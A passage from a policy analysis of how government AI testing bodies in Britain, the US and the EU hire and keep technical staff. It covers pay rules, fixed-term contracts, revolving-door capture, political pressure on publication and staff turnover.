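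For a parent, the comparison can go the other way. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu estimated net monthly pay under the 2024 call for someone who had moved to Brussels and lived with a partner. They would take home about €4,180 with two years' experience and about €4,670 with more than five, a difference of €490. Having two children under six would add another €1,500, raising the second figure to €6,170. EU pay depends much more on a family's needs than on the scarcity of a person's skills, which is reasonable for a civil service but does little to attract researchers in their twenties.

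### What the Commission can change by itself

| Subject | Possible now | Needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A first 3b contract of three years | More than six years on 3b contracts |
| Starting pay | Any grade in function group IV | Pay above the scale, or a start above a grade's first step |
| Nationality | Exceptions for non-EU citizens | An end to the general rule |
| Languages | A lower standard in the second language if the job allows it | An exemption from the second language |
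| Tests | A delay of up to three years, or new testing rules | Nothing |

The Commission could offer specialists longer first contracts and higher pay, although the AI Office's calls mention neither possibility. It chooses to limit the first contract to one year, but its 2017 rules allow up to three. If it put a specialist in grade 18, the basic salary would be €8,250 a month, 64% more than in grade 14. With the expatriation allowance, that would be about €115,000 (£100,000) a year before deductions, which is close to the bottom of the UK institute's Level 5.

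One explanation is that an exception for one group could lead others to ask for the same. If AI specialists start in grade 18 because companies want to hire them, the Commission's cybersecurity experts and economists can make much the same argument. Officials who were hired through a competition may also resent a newcomer who skipped it and earns as much as they do. Such exceptions are lawful, but the Commission would have to defend each one to its staff representatives, which would be unpleasant.

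The European Commission has reason to be nervous about the nationality of its hires. In 2023 it appointed Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. The rules allowed the appointment, but she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. The backlash would probably be at least as strong against an American hired to examine American companies' AI models.

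### Are the rigid rules worth keeping?

The best argument for a common pay scale and published hiring criteria is that the Commission serves 27 countries whose governments don't entirely trust each other. The scale prevents a Danish engineer from negotiating a far higher salary than a Bulgarian one for the same work just because Danish employers pay more. The criteria make it harder for a government to get its own people into an office that will investigate companies in several member states.

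Candidates also benefit from certainty, since before applying they can work out their likely grade and the latest date on which the job can end. If the Commission ends a fixed-term contract early, it must give notice and normally pay a third of the basic salary for the time left. A grade 14 specialist dismissed one year into a three-year contract would get eight months' salary, about €40,000. A similar rule at the US centre wouldn't have stopped the White House from objecting to Collin Burns, but it would have required compensation for removing someone mid-contract. The AI Office's one-year contracts weaken this protection because there is rarely much time left to compensate.

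Critics rightly reply that a testing body has to compete with companies that hire much faster, but the rules explain only part of the difference in speed. No law required the Commission to take more than a year to choose among the outside candidates for lead scientific adviser, or to recruit 40 people through a single annual pool. Critics have a stronger case against the pay rules and the six-year limit, because the Commission can adjust pay only within its scale and can't change the limit at all.

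The rules haven't stopped the office from growing. According to Kroet, it had about 100 staff in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of that year. But those totals include lawyers, policy officers and assistants, so they are weak evidence of whether the office can attract people who know how to test an advanced model.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

EU legislators last made a large change to the 3b limit in 2013, when they raised it from three years to six. The limit was still six years in the version of the law in force in January 2026. The annual pay update of July 2025 raised the whole scale but included no specific measure for AI specialists.

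In October 2026 a group of outside advisers led by Catherine Day, a former head of the Commission's civil service, published proposals for the Commission's future. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reported that the group wants the Commission to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and to run trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year. These proposals concern the Commission's own use of AI. They might create more jobs for people who understand the technology, but they would not let the AI Office keep a 3b specialist beyond six years.

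## Does fast hiring invite capture?

The 15 people whom the UK institute reported hiring under its class approval in 2025 have two-year contracts, and the EU AI Office's contract agents must leave within six years. Many will look for another job well before then, and the companies whose models they test are among the likeliest employers. Critics fear that such people will go easy on those companies. Their argument has four premises:

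- A testing body needs people who have worked for AI companies or will do so later.
- Ties to a company can bend a person's judgement of it.
- Staff loans, short contracts and low pay make those ties stronger.
- The existing safeguards do not remove the effect.

The case against fast hiring in particular depends on the claim about secondments, contracts and pay. Without that claim, the argument would apply equally to career officials, who can also hope for a job in industry.

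### Moves between government and the companies

AI companies have supplied some of the most senior technical staff at the UK and US testing bodies. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK institute, where he became chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was once OpenAI's governance lead, as Markson reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the US centre in July 2026, had led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Others came from universities and non-profits, so not every post requires company experience, but a testing body needs some staff who have it because few outsiders know how developers train and protect their newest models.

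Departures are harder to trace. DSIT's published list for 2025 includes two AI officials who went to Anthropic. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February and joined the company's policy division on 18 March. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and started as a member of Anthropic's technical staff the next day. Neither job title mentions the institute. DSIT's list for January to March 2026 contains no move to a frontier AI company (DSIT, 2026).

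These lists reveal little about the institute, because the department has to publish details only for directors, deputy directors and their equivalents. Even a Level 7 researcher's base pay suggests a grade just below deputy director. Such researchers' total pay is high enough to put them in the Civil Service Commission's public table if they are hired through an exception. But whether the department must publish details when they leave seems to depend only on their grade, so the public may never learn where they went.

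More is known about the leaders. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) concerns a paid advisory job at Anthropic for Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as Prime Minister. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that Clifford was on the institute's advisory board from November 2023 and was still on it in February 2025. He joined Anthropic about a year and a half later. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a non-profit research organisation.

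### Four ties that can bend judgement

People often use "capture" for several kinds of dependence that call for different remedies.

| Tie | What strengthens it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Money in a company | Recruiting founders, investors and staff with shares | Selling the shares, or staying out of decisions |
| Hope of a job there | Short contracts and low pay | Limits on the next job, or a secure post |
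| A shared outlook | Recruiting from a small circle | Recruiting from several fields |
| Need for the company's models | Testing by voluntary agreement | A legal right to test |

Sharing the AI companies' outlook can affect officials' judgment even if they own no shares in the companies and don't want to work for them. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take", and put it down partly to his "AI lab blinders". He also thinks groupthink helps keep the companies' safety teams within a narrow range of strategies. He apparently needed time outside a company to see this, which suggests that a testing body staffed by recent arrivals from AI companies would share more of the companies' assumptions than one with long-serving staff.

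Hiring from a single circle of people who share an outlook can make a testing body too harsh on AI companies as well as too lenient. Some critics of foundation-funded fellows worry that the fellows exaggerate catastrophic risks, and someone who joins a testing body because AI frightens them may read an ambiguous result as evidence of danger.

Testers would still need access to companies' models even if they were all career officials. In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including versions with weakened or missing safeguards. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) noted that this testing depends on the developers sharing information. The UK institute has had close relations with companies from the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking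 in AI* (2026) traced its origin to a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What happened in other agencies

Economists have studied the "revolving door" between government and industry for years, and their results conflict in a useful way.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares how US patent examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and much of this leniency extended to firms they might have hoped to join. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The patents were also worse, judging by how often later patents cited them.

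At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, lawyers who later joined private law firms had, by contrast, been tougher on average than the rest. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues tracked 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Firms that defend companies want to hire lawyers who are good at these cases, and winning them is the best way to show that skill. However, they also found some signs of leniency among SEC lawyers based in Washington.

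The evidence on bank supervisors also goes against the idea that they simply trade leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used published CVs to track moves between American bank regulators and the private sector. More supervisors left when enforcement was intense, whereas a trade of leniency for jobs should have led more to leave when it was weak. Strict enforcement may make banks want people who understand the rules, but that would also give supervisors a reason to prefer complicated rules.

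Credit-rating analysts, who work for private agencies, are probably the closest comparison with AI testers, because they issue opinions and can't fine anyone. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but the researchers found no such inflation in their ratings of other companies.

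Someone can be strict in general and still be lenient towards one company, so an audit of an institute's average strictness could miss that leniency.

### Would AI testers behave the same way?

Testers at the UK institute and the US centre can neither give a firm something valuable, as a patent examiner can, nor cost it a great deal, as an SEC lawyer can. According to Transformer, neither the federal government nor the leading companies are legally obliged to act on the US centre's advice, and the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers. A company would therefore gain less from a friendly tester than from a friendly patent examiner. The older studies probably apply better to the EU AI Office, which has legal powers over developers.

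A tester could still help a future employer by choosing an easy test, softening a summary or leaving out a doubtful result. Outsiders would find such choices hard to spot because they can't rerun a test on an unreleased model.

The small number of potential employers also makes the problem worse. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a tester who hopes to work for two or three of them could be biased across much of the institute's work. By contrast, a patent examiner who favours one future employer still treats most applicants normally.

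The result for SEC lawyers suggests that the prospect of an industry job could also encourage testers to be thorough. AI companies pay people to find flaws in their models, and a tester who never finds any has little to put on a CV. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for one model and Anthropic's for two others listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute. (They listed none found by the US centre.) This is some evidence that the institute's staff do not hold back, but companies generally want to know about flaws they can fix before release. It would be stronger evidence of independence if the institute found a model too dangerous to release when its developer wanted to release it, but no such case is public.

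The method used for credit ratings could help detect capture. The British and American bodies sometimes test the same model, so comparing their results might show whether one was consistently more lenient toward a company that later hired its staff. With so few models and testers, it would take years to tell bias from chance.

### Do short contracts and low pay make it worse?

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers mostly held permanent jobs, so their behaviour can't show that fixed terms cause leniency. None of these four studies compares permanent with temporary staff. The claim that short contracts strengthen ties is therefore an inference about incentives, although a reasonable one.

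Suppose a Level 7 researcher on £145,000 could get £300,000 from an AI company. If they had a permanent contract, the company job would pay £155,000 a year more than staying. If their contract was about to end and their next best offer was a university post at £70,000, the company job would pay £230,000 a year more than the alternative. This difference could matter even if the researcher plans nothing dishonest and only hesitates over one sentence in a report about a company they have applied to.

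Low pay makes the company's offer more tempting, but it also makes people who care most about money less likely to join. Someone who has turned down a large salary to work for the government may be harder to influence than a better-paid colleague who hasn't. Higher pay would reduce the temptation but attract more people who are open to it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

Staff on loan have the most direct conflict of interest, but they seem to make up few of the testing bodies' hires. Companies can't lend staff to the US centre through IPA assignments, and none of the UK institute's 15 recruits was on loan.

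The UK institute's parent department has borrowed staff from organisations with an interest in AI policy. openDemocracy reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent the official straight back to the same job while remaining their employer.

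### Disclosure, sale and recusal

Disclosure lets outsiders judge a tie, but only if it comes in time. The department took 16 months to publish Hogarth's holdings. The public table of class appointments lists no interests for the engineers in it.

Selling shares removes a researcher's financial tie to a former employer, but the researcher may still hope for a job there or share the company's outlook. Selling may also be difficult if the company is still private, since it may restrict who can buy its shares.

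Recusal, which means staying out of particular decisions, covers more situations but leaves fewer people to do the work. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, put the US centre's staff at roughly 30 in August 2026. If a centre that size had four people who could test for biological risks, and two came from the company whose model was being tested, recusal would halve the team.

Clifford's case shows another weakness: his recusal may have worked well, but outsiders had no way to check. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that before he joined Anthropic, a government department reviewed his plan to keep chairing ARIA, the research funding agency, and approved safeguards. He would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, and Anthropic said he had no part in the licence talks.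 Nobody accused him of acting improperly, but he announced his resignation five days after starting the new job. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked what safeguards existed, and its chair wanted to see the assessments even after he resigned.

In the United States, the same criminal conflict-of-interest laws cover borrowed staff and other federal employees. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code bars them from working on matters that affect the finances of any organisation with which they are negotiating a job. A tester discussing a job with OpenAI would presumably have to stop testing its models. But the section applies only once negotiations or an agreement exist, so a tester who only hopes for an offer can carry on. Separate ethics rules generally bar new recruits from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless an official authorises them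 to take part.

Section 207 permanently bans former government employees from lobbying about specific matters they worked on, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job at an AI company or advising it behind the scenes.

### Britain's rules on leaving

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) cover jobs that British civil servants take after leaving government, and explicitly include people on fixed-term contracts. The rules aim to stop officials from letting the prospect of a future job influence their work, exploiting their contacts or inside information after they leave, or giving one company an unfair advantage over its rivals.

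| Grade on leaving | How long the rules apply | Who decides | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director general or above | Two years | The Prime Minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission | The Commission's advice |
| Director or deputy director | Two years | The department | A summary |
| Below deputy director | Usually one year | The department | Nothing |

The most senior group must apply before taking any job. Others must apply only in certain situations, such as after recent official dealings with the new employer or access to its competitors' sensitive information. Almost anyone who had tested unreleased models from several companies would have to apply. The department can impose a waiting period, ban lobbying or keep the person away from part of the new employer's business, for up to two years. The rules themselves set no penalty for ignoring these restrictions.

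The two moves to Anthropic show how the department used these powers in 2025. McGregor, whose new job was in external affairs, had to withdraw from all live policy discussions immediately and could not engage with the government for three months after leaving. For a year, she could not lobby for policies that would particularly benefit Anthropic, although she could work on its existing agreement with the government. Lowe, whose new job was technical, had no waiting period or lobbying ban, and his main obligation was not to use privileged information from his government work.

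That difference makes sense if the danger is lobbying. At a testing body, a greater danger is that an engineer carries one company's secrets to another, and a promise not to use them is hard to enforce once the engineer is building similar systems. A wait of three to six months would help more, because details of an unreleased model lose much of their value once it is released. Six months for a Level 7 researcher would cost £72,500 in salary if the institute paid them in full and couldn't find them other work. Longer waits would also put off recruits who want to return to industry, and the institute needs some of them.

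The system for senior officials changed on 13 October 2025, when the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments closed. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reported that its former chair, Eric Pickles, had called it "dead in the water, next to useless". The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of the most senior officials and special advisers. In *Advising on exits* (2025), Stuart said she would head a panel of four commissioners overseeing these cases. From 2026 the Commission would also audit how departments handled their other cases. The government asked the Commission to recommend ways to strengthen the rules, but kept the power to set them.

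The Civil Service Commission's new role in advising on officials' next jobs barely applies to the institute. The director's advertised salary suggests a grade below director general, so the department would decide even the director's case. One application that the Commission did receive came from a former government chief digital officer who wanted a part-time seat on the advisory board of an AI trade body. But a tester with recent knowledge of three companies' unreleased models would not need the Commission's advice to join a fourth company.

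The audits could narrow that gap if the Commission looks specifically at testing bodies. Isabel Doverty, the old committee's last chair, warned that the restructuring alone was not enough and wanted more commitment from departments (Markson, *The end of Acoba*, 2025). A department that struggles to recruit AI specialists has a reason to avoid a reputation for blocking their next job.

### When the pressure comes from the government

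A testing body can also lose its independence to the ministers or officials who control it. The conflict rules above were not written to prevent this, because officials are normally expected to take instructions from the government. The US centre's experience in 2026 shows how extensive such control can be.

On 5 May the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the page disappeared a few days later. According to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), staff were ordered to take it down and given no explanation. Gold's sources said the White House had requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump was planning. They added that the centre then had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

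Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to Budd's (2026) letter to two White House officials, it told the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

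Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws could show attackers which model to use and what to ask it. Budd, a Republican senator, accepted that the security agencies had a role, but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that the centre's findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models. Security concerns also don't explain the deletion of the page, which announced agreements with companies.

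The halt was not complete. In July the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan required it to study them. He asked for a reply by 1 September explaining the halt. In November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

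The reporting line had been changing too. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to help manage the centre, according to an account Reuters relayed in October. The three officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The later report of an informal reporting line came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

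According to the Associated Press, critics worry that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or weaken findings to please the industry. Supporters of the move thought it could bring the centre more attention and money. They have a point, since the centre had little influence where it was. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

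None of these reports shows that the White House changed a test result. The clearer harm is that the public can't tell whether it did. Secrecy may also weaken the incentive that seems to have made SEC lawyers strict. If the centre can't publish, a tester's best work is visible mainly to the company whose model they tested, and that company may be deciding whether to hire them.

Fast hiring explains only part of this. Burns's quick removal showed how easily a director without job protection can be removed, and staff on probation or fixed terms have more reason to avoid a dispute. But the White House could also have ordered a team of permanent officials to delete a page or stop publishing, and they would probably have obeyed.

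Working closely with the head of government doesn't have to end this way. In 2025 Jade Leung became an adviser reporting directly to Prime Minister Keir Starmer while remaining the UK institute's chief technology officer. Her dual role carries some of the same risk, since a prime minister's adviser may not want to publish something that embarrasses the prime minister. But the government announced the arrangement, and the institute kept publishing. Transformer suggests that putting the US centre into law would help insulate it from politics. To protect its publications, the law would also have to specify when the centre must publish and who may block publication.

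## Does fast hiring cost continuity?

The White House changed what the US centre published without removing its testers. A testing body can also lose its ability to test when the people who know how to do it leave. They leave in three main ways, each of which gives the body a different amount of warning.

| How people go | Who decides | Warning | What might keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract expires | Both sides, when they sign it | The whole term | An extension or a permanent post |
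| The employee resigns | The employee | The notice period | Better pay, work or prospects |
| The employer dismisses them | The employer | Sometimes none | Legal job protection |

Fast hiring makes it more likely that staff will be lost through expiring appointments, resignation or dismissal. The quickest British appointments are fixed-term. Engineers whom companies would hire within a week can also leave at short notice. A body that has just recruited most of its staff has many people on probation, when they are easiest to dismiss.

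### How many posts stand empty

Two sums give a rough idea of the damage:

Departures a year = staff ÷ average stay in years

Empty posts = departures a year × years needed to fill a post

The second is a case of Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. The average number of people in a queue equals the rate at which they join multiplied by their average wait. Here the queue consists of empty posts.

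Take a body with 100 filled posts, which is about the size of the UK institute's technical staff in mid-2026. If people stay two years on average, 50 leave every year. If each replacement takes four months, about 17 more posts stand empty at any time, but if it takes two weeks, only about two do. (A body with a budget for exactly 100 posts would fill about 86 of them in the four-month case and leave 14 empty.)

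| Average stay | Leave each year | Empty, two weeks to refill | Empty, four months | Empty, 219 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 2 | 17 | 30 |
| 3 years | 33 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 years | 20 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

The last column uses the earlier estimate for a British research engineer who is hired through open competition and needs mid-level clearance. An exception could cut that time to 119 days at best, which is close to the four-month column. So for jobs that need a new clearance, the institute's special hiring power might reduce the number of empty posts from 30 to about 16, but not to two.

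Short terms are therefore workable only while the fast hiring power lasts. Suppose a body whose staff stay two years can refill a post in two weeks, then loses that power and needs four months. Within a few months it would have about 15 more empty posts, even though nobody had left early. If its staff stayed five years, it would have about six more. The UK institute keeps its power only as long as the Civil Service Commission continues to approve it, and the Commission describes exceptions as "by definition, exceptional".

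A hiring freeze is the extreme case, because vacant posts cannbe filled until it ends. The American freeze of 2025 lasted almost nine months. A centre of 30 people who each stay two years would have lost about 11 of them in that time and, without an exemption, replaced none.

Advance notice shortens the time a post sits empty. If an engineer gives 60 days' notice and the body starts looking that day, a 119-day search leaves the post empty for 59 days. When a contract has a fixed end date, the body can in principle start early enough to avoid a gap, and it may even be able to pay for the old and new engineers to overlap for a month. This makes expiry the easiest kind of departure to manage, if someone keeps track of the end dates.

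The sums leave out the time new staff take to become useful. If each works at half speed for the first six months, a body that takes on 50 people a year loses the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time staff, on top of its empty posts. If staff stay five years, it needs fewer hires and loses the equivalent of five. The sums also leave out the time experienced staff spend interviewing and training newcomers.

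Two bodies with the same average stay can also differ in how much institutional memory they keep. If everyone leaves after exactly two years, no current employee has been there longer than that. If people leave at random, some after six months and others after six years, the average stay can still be two years, but more than a third of the staff at any time will have served longer. The body with identical two-year contracts therefore has less institutional memory, even though both have the same number of empty posts.

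Memory matters in testing because results often depend on small choices. An engineer may have changed how a test scores a half-finished cyberattack, or given one model extra attempts because its connection kept failing. If that engineer leaves without recording the reason, a successor can rerun the test but can't tell whether a higher score next year means a more dangerous model. Good records and shared software reduce this loss. The UK institute released Inspect, its framework for running tests, as open-source software in 2024, so the code, at least, remains available when its developers leave.

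### When the institute's contracts end

The institute's 15 recruits of 2025 have 24-month contracts. If each recruit started at about the time the department reported the hire to the Civil Service Commission, three contracts end in April 2027, one in May, four in July, one in September and six in October. The first three to end include those of the head of testing and the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend).

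These won't be the first contracts to run out. In the summer of 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised for research engineers on terms of 12 to 24 months and asked them to commit to at least 12. The advert labelled the job "Temporary (not fair and open)". Someone who started that autumn on a 24-month term would have reached its end in autumn 2026, and must by now have left, won another post or obtained an extension.

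An extension beyond two years needs the Commission's approval, even if the contract lapses and the same person is quickly reappointed. The extensions that other bodies get tend to be short. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), which covers January, lists five extensions of between five and 12 months, all for people on secondment and none at the institute. In two of the five cases, the Commission also had to approve the original appointment retrospectively, so those departments had evidently missed at least one deadline. One month is a small sample, and the Commission might well be more generous to a body it has praised. The five extensions averaged a little over eight months. If everyone at a 100-person body stayed that much beyond two years, departures would fall from 50 a year to 37, which would help but would not solve the basic problem.

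Exception 10, which turns temporary appointments into permanent ones, isn't available to the institute's engineers. The Civil Service Commission's rules limit it to temporary staff hired in the two most junior administrative grades or equivalent industrial grades, or up to one grade higher if they joined through a government employment scheme. The person must have served 12 months, and the department must use a fair, merit-based process that the Commission has approved beforehand. The Commission's *Exceptions Forms* page, updated in March 2026, still describes the conversion of temporary staff in the same narrow way.

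The rules seem designed for a clerk who took a temporary job and did it well, which is defensible. Giving a permanent £135,000 post without a competition to someone a manager already knows is much closer to what the 2010 Act was meant to stop. The Commission can approve other "classes of appointment" in exceptional circumstances, so it could probably create a route for AI researchers, but that would be a much larger concession than the class approval.

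Such a researcher also cannot easily leave and come back. Exception 5 lets departments reappoint former civil servants within five years, at their old grade or lower, but only if they originally won an open competition or later became permanent under Exception 10. An engineer who won a competition in 2025 could spend three years at an AI company and return without entering another, but a colleague who joined under the class approval could not. This is an odd result for a body that might benefit a great deal from people who move between government and AI companies.

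The remaining route is to win an open competition for a lasting post. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* advert, from April 2026, may be for such a post, since it refers to fair and open competition and gives no end date. It offers the same £85,000 to £135,000 as the 2024 advert. Someone already doing the work would have an advantage, but the institute would have to appoint the best candidate, who might be someone else.

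The department also said it could not sponsor visas through that campaign, although the institute can sponsor them for technical jobs, according to its careers page. An American researcher who needs the department's sponsorship to work in Britain might therefore have been unable to compete for the post that would have let them stay.

Under the Fixed-term Employees Regulations of 2002, people whose successive fixed-term contracts add up to four years normally become permanent unless the employer can justify another fixed term. A two-year extension would bring an engineer who has already served two years to that point, which might make the department wary of asking for one.

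In 2024 DSIT justified the institute's short-term appointments by saying it needed skills "not currently available to the Civil Service". If everyone with those skills leaves after two years, the department will be able to give the same justification in 2030. Other staff can preserve some of the institute's knowledge. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert described a body of around 250 people, with a mixture of researchers and experienced civil servants. Civil servants on permanent terms can keep the files and maintain relationships with ministers, though they probably can't explain why a test failed.

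Some of the most important departures have nothing to do with expiring contracts. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page described Geoffrey Irving, its best-known chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, its first research director, as "former". A permanent contract would probably not have kept either of them, since Irving wanted to start a non-profit and Gal already had his post at Oxford.

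### How many Talent Surge recruits stayed

American retention figures are worse than the British rules would suggest, though they cover a much broader group. Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Moves to Hire 1,000 Engineers to Power AI Projects* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report, cites a 2024 Biden administration statement that the Talent Surge had produced about 200 hires. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said about 75 of them still worked in government in December 2025.

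That is 38% of the hires, or 30% if the right starting number is the 250 that OPM announced in November 2024. Someone who moved between agencies presumably still counts as having stayed, so individual teams may have lost even more.

The figure can also be used to estimate the average stay roughly. If the 200 arrived, on average, in April 2024 and then left at a steady rate, an average stay of about 20 months would leave 75 of them 20 months later. That is a little less than the two years in the model. A 100-person body with that average stay would lose about 60 people a year.

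The steady rate is certainly wrong, because 2025 was an unusual year. Roughly one in seven civilian federal employees left the government, and a much higher proportion of the recruits did. Some were on one-year fellowships or other temporary appointments that would have ended under any president, and some surely resigned. Others were still on probation when the dismissals began. Kupor didn't break the departures down by cause, and he wanted the programme he was launching to compare favourably with the old one, so I would trust the direction of the number more than its size.

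The government also closed or cut the teams that such recruits might have joined. The General Services Administration shut 18F, its in-house software consultancy, in March 2025, as Federal News Network reported. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which ran the administration's cuts, also carried out what Fortune (2026) describes as the "gutting" that year of the US Digital Corps, a Biden-era scheme for early-career technologists. The Tech Force could also disrupt continuity by design, because if OPM fills the 1,000 places and everyone serves the full two years, the whole class will leave at about the same time in 2028.

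### The dismissals of 2025

New federal employees have few rights to appeal against dismissal during their probation. In February 2025 the Trump administration used this to cut the workforce quickly. The cuts particularly threatened the US centre, which had started hiring only about a year earlier.

Press reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 probationary staff and that the centre could be among the worst hit. NIST dismissed far fewer, about 70 people, in early March. A federal judge in Maryland soon ordered Commerce and other departments to reinstate dismissed probationers, but an appeals court suspended the order in April.

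It is unclear how many of the 70 worked at the centre, so there is no basis for saying that the dismissals removed most of its staff. The centre survived, took a new name in June and was advertising for researchers again by December. The threat of job losses alone may have done some harm, since an engineer who reads in February that their job is about to disappear will probably respond to recruiters. But nobody seems to have counted how many people left for that reason.

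The model helps to explain why a fast-growing body is so exposed. If a body has 100 staff who arrive at an even pace and each stay exactly two years, 50 of them are in their first year at any time. If they stay five years, 20 are. High turnover therefore leaves more people on probation, when a hostile or careless government can easily dismiss them, and their replacements start on probation too. The centre's recent recruits may also need a certificate to stay beyond their probationary year, so a manager who forgets the paperwork could lose a good researcher.

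A career post gives less protection than it used to. An order in the Federal Register (2026) concerns officials who influence policy, on the grounds that an elected president must be able to remove them for misconduct or poor performance. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency*, the administration said in June 2026 that it was removing civil service protections from about 8,000 people in more than 4,800 distinct positions. The Partnership, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, then found that some new job postings for electronics engineers carried the same status. It isn't clear whether any of the centre's jobs are affected, but a researcher who chose a permanent federal job over a fixed term might find that the permanent job was easier to end.

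### The case for short terms

The most obvious advantage of short terms is recruitment. A researcher who would never join the civil service for life may agree to two years, especially if their old employer is likely to take them back. TechInformed argues that two years in the Tech Force is long enough to finish a working system and short enough to limit what a senior engineer gives up by leaving industry.

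The Standard's *Trump's AI hiring campaign draws interest from 25,000 hopefuls* offers some evidence of demand. It reports the government's figure of 25,000 people interested in the first 1,000 places, which Reuters could not verify. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the short term attracted people. The jobs paid about $130,000 to $195,000 and were aimed at early-career workers, who might have been just as interested in a permanent post. The private companies involved had agreed to consider former members for jobs but had made no firm promise to hire them.

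AI also changes so quickly that knowledge goes stale, which is a good reason for a testing body to have some newcomers. Someone who left a company in 2023 has never seen how it trains its current models, and a steady flow of recruits keeps the body up to date. This is a weaker reason for making everyone leave, because testers who examine unreleased models from several companies learn things that few people inside any one company can. Their knowledge may be fresher after two years than when they arrived.

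Short terms also let managers end a weak appointment without a long dismissal process, and a body whose task disappears isn't left with staff it doesn't need. But good engineers' terms expire too, and the body loses them unless it has a way to keep them. Probation deals with bad appointments more precisely, provided that managers use it to judge people's work.

The strongest example is the Pentagon's DARPA, which has roughly 100 programme managers, who usually leave after three to five years. Each arrives with an idea, gets money to pursue it and knows that time is short. DARPA's admirers credit this turnover with much of the agency's willingness to take risks and to drop projects that aren't working. Its record, which includes the network that led to the internet, is a good reason to take the example seriously.

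DARPA's terms are about twice as long as the UK institute's, though. With 100 managers staying an average of four years, 25 leave each year, and about eight posts are empty at any time if each takes four months to fill. DARPA has also had special powers to hire technical experts since the late 1990s, so it can plan on replacing people quickly, which a body with a recent pilot scheme can't.

DARPA's work also differs from a testing body's. Its managers mostly pay universities and companies to do research, so when a manager leaves, the scientists who did the experiments are still in their laboratories. At a testing body, the people who ran the experiments are the ones who leave. A DARPA programme is also supposed to end, and a new manager who abandons the last one's ideas may be doing what the agency wants. A testing body has to be able to compare each new model fairly with the last, which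 is harder if a successor starts afresh every two years.
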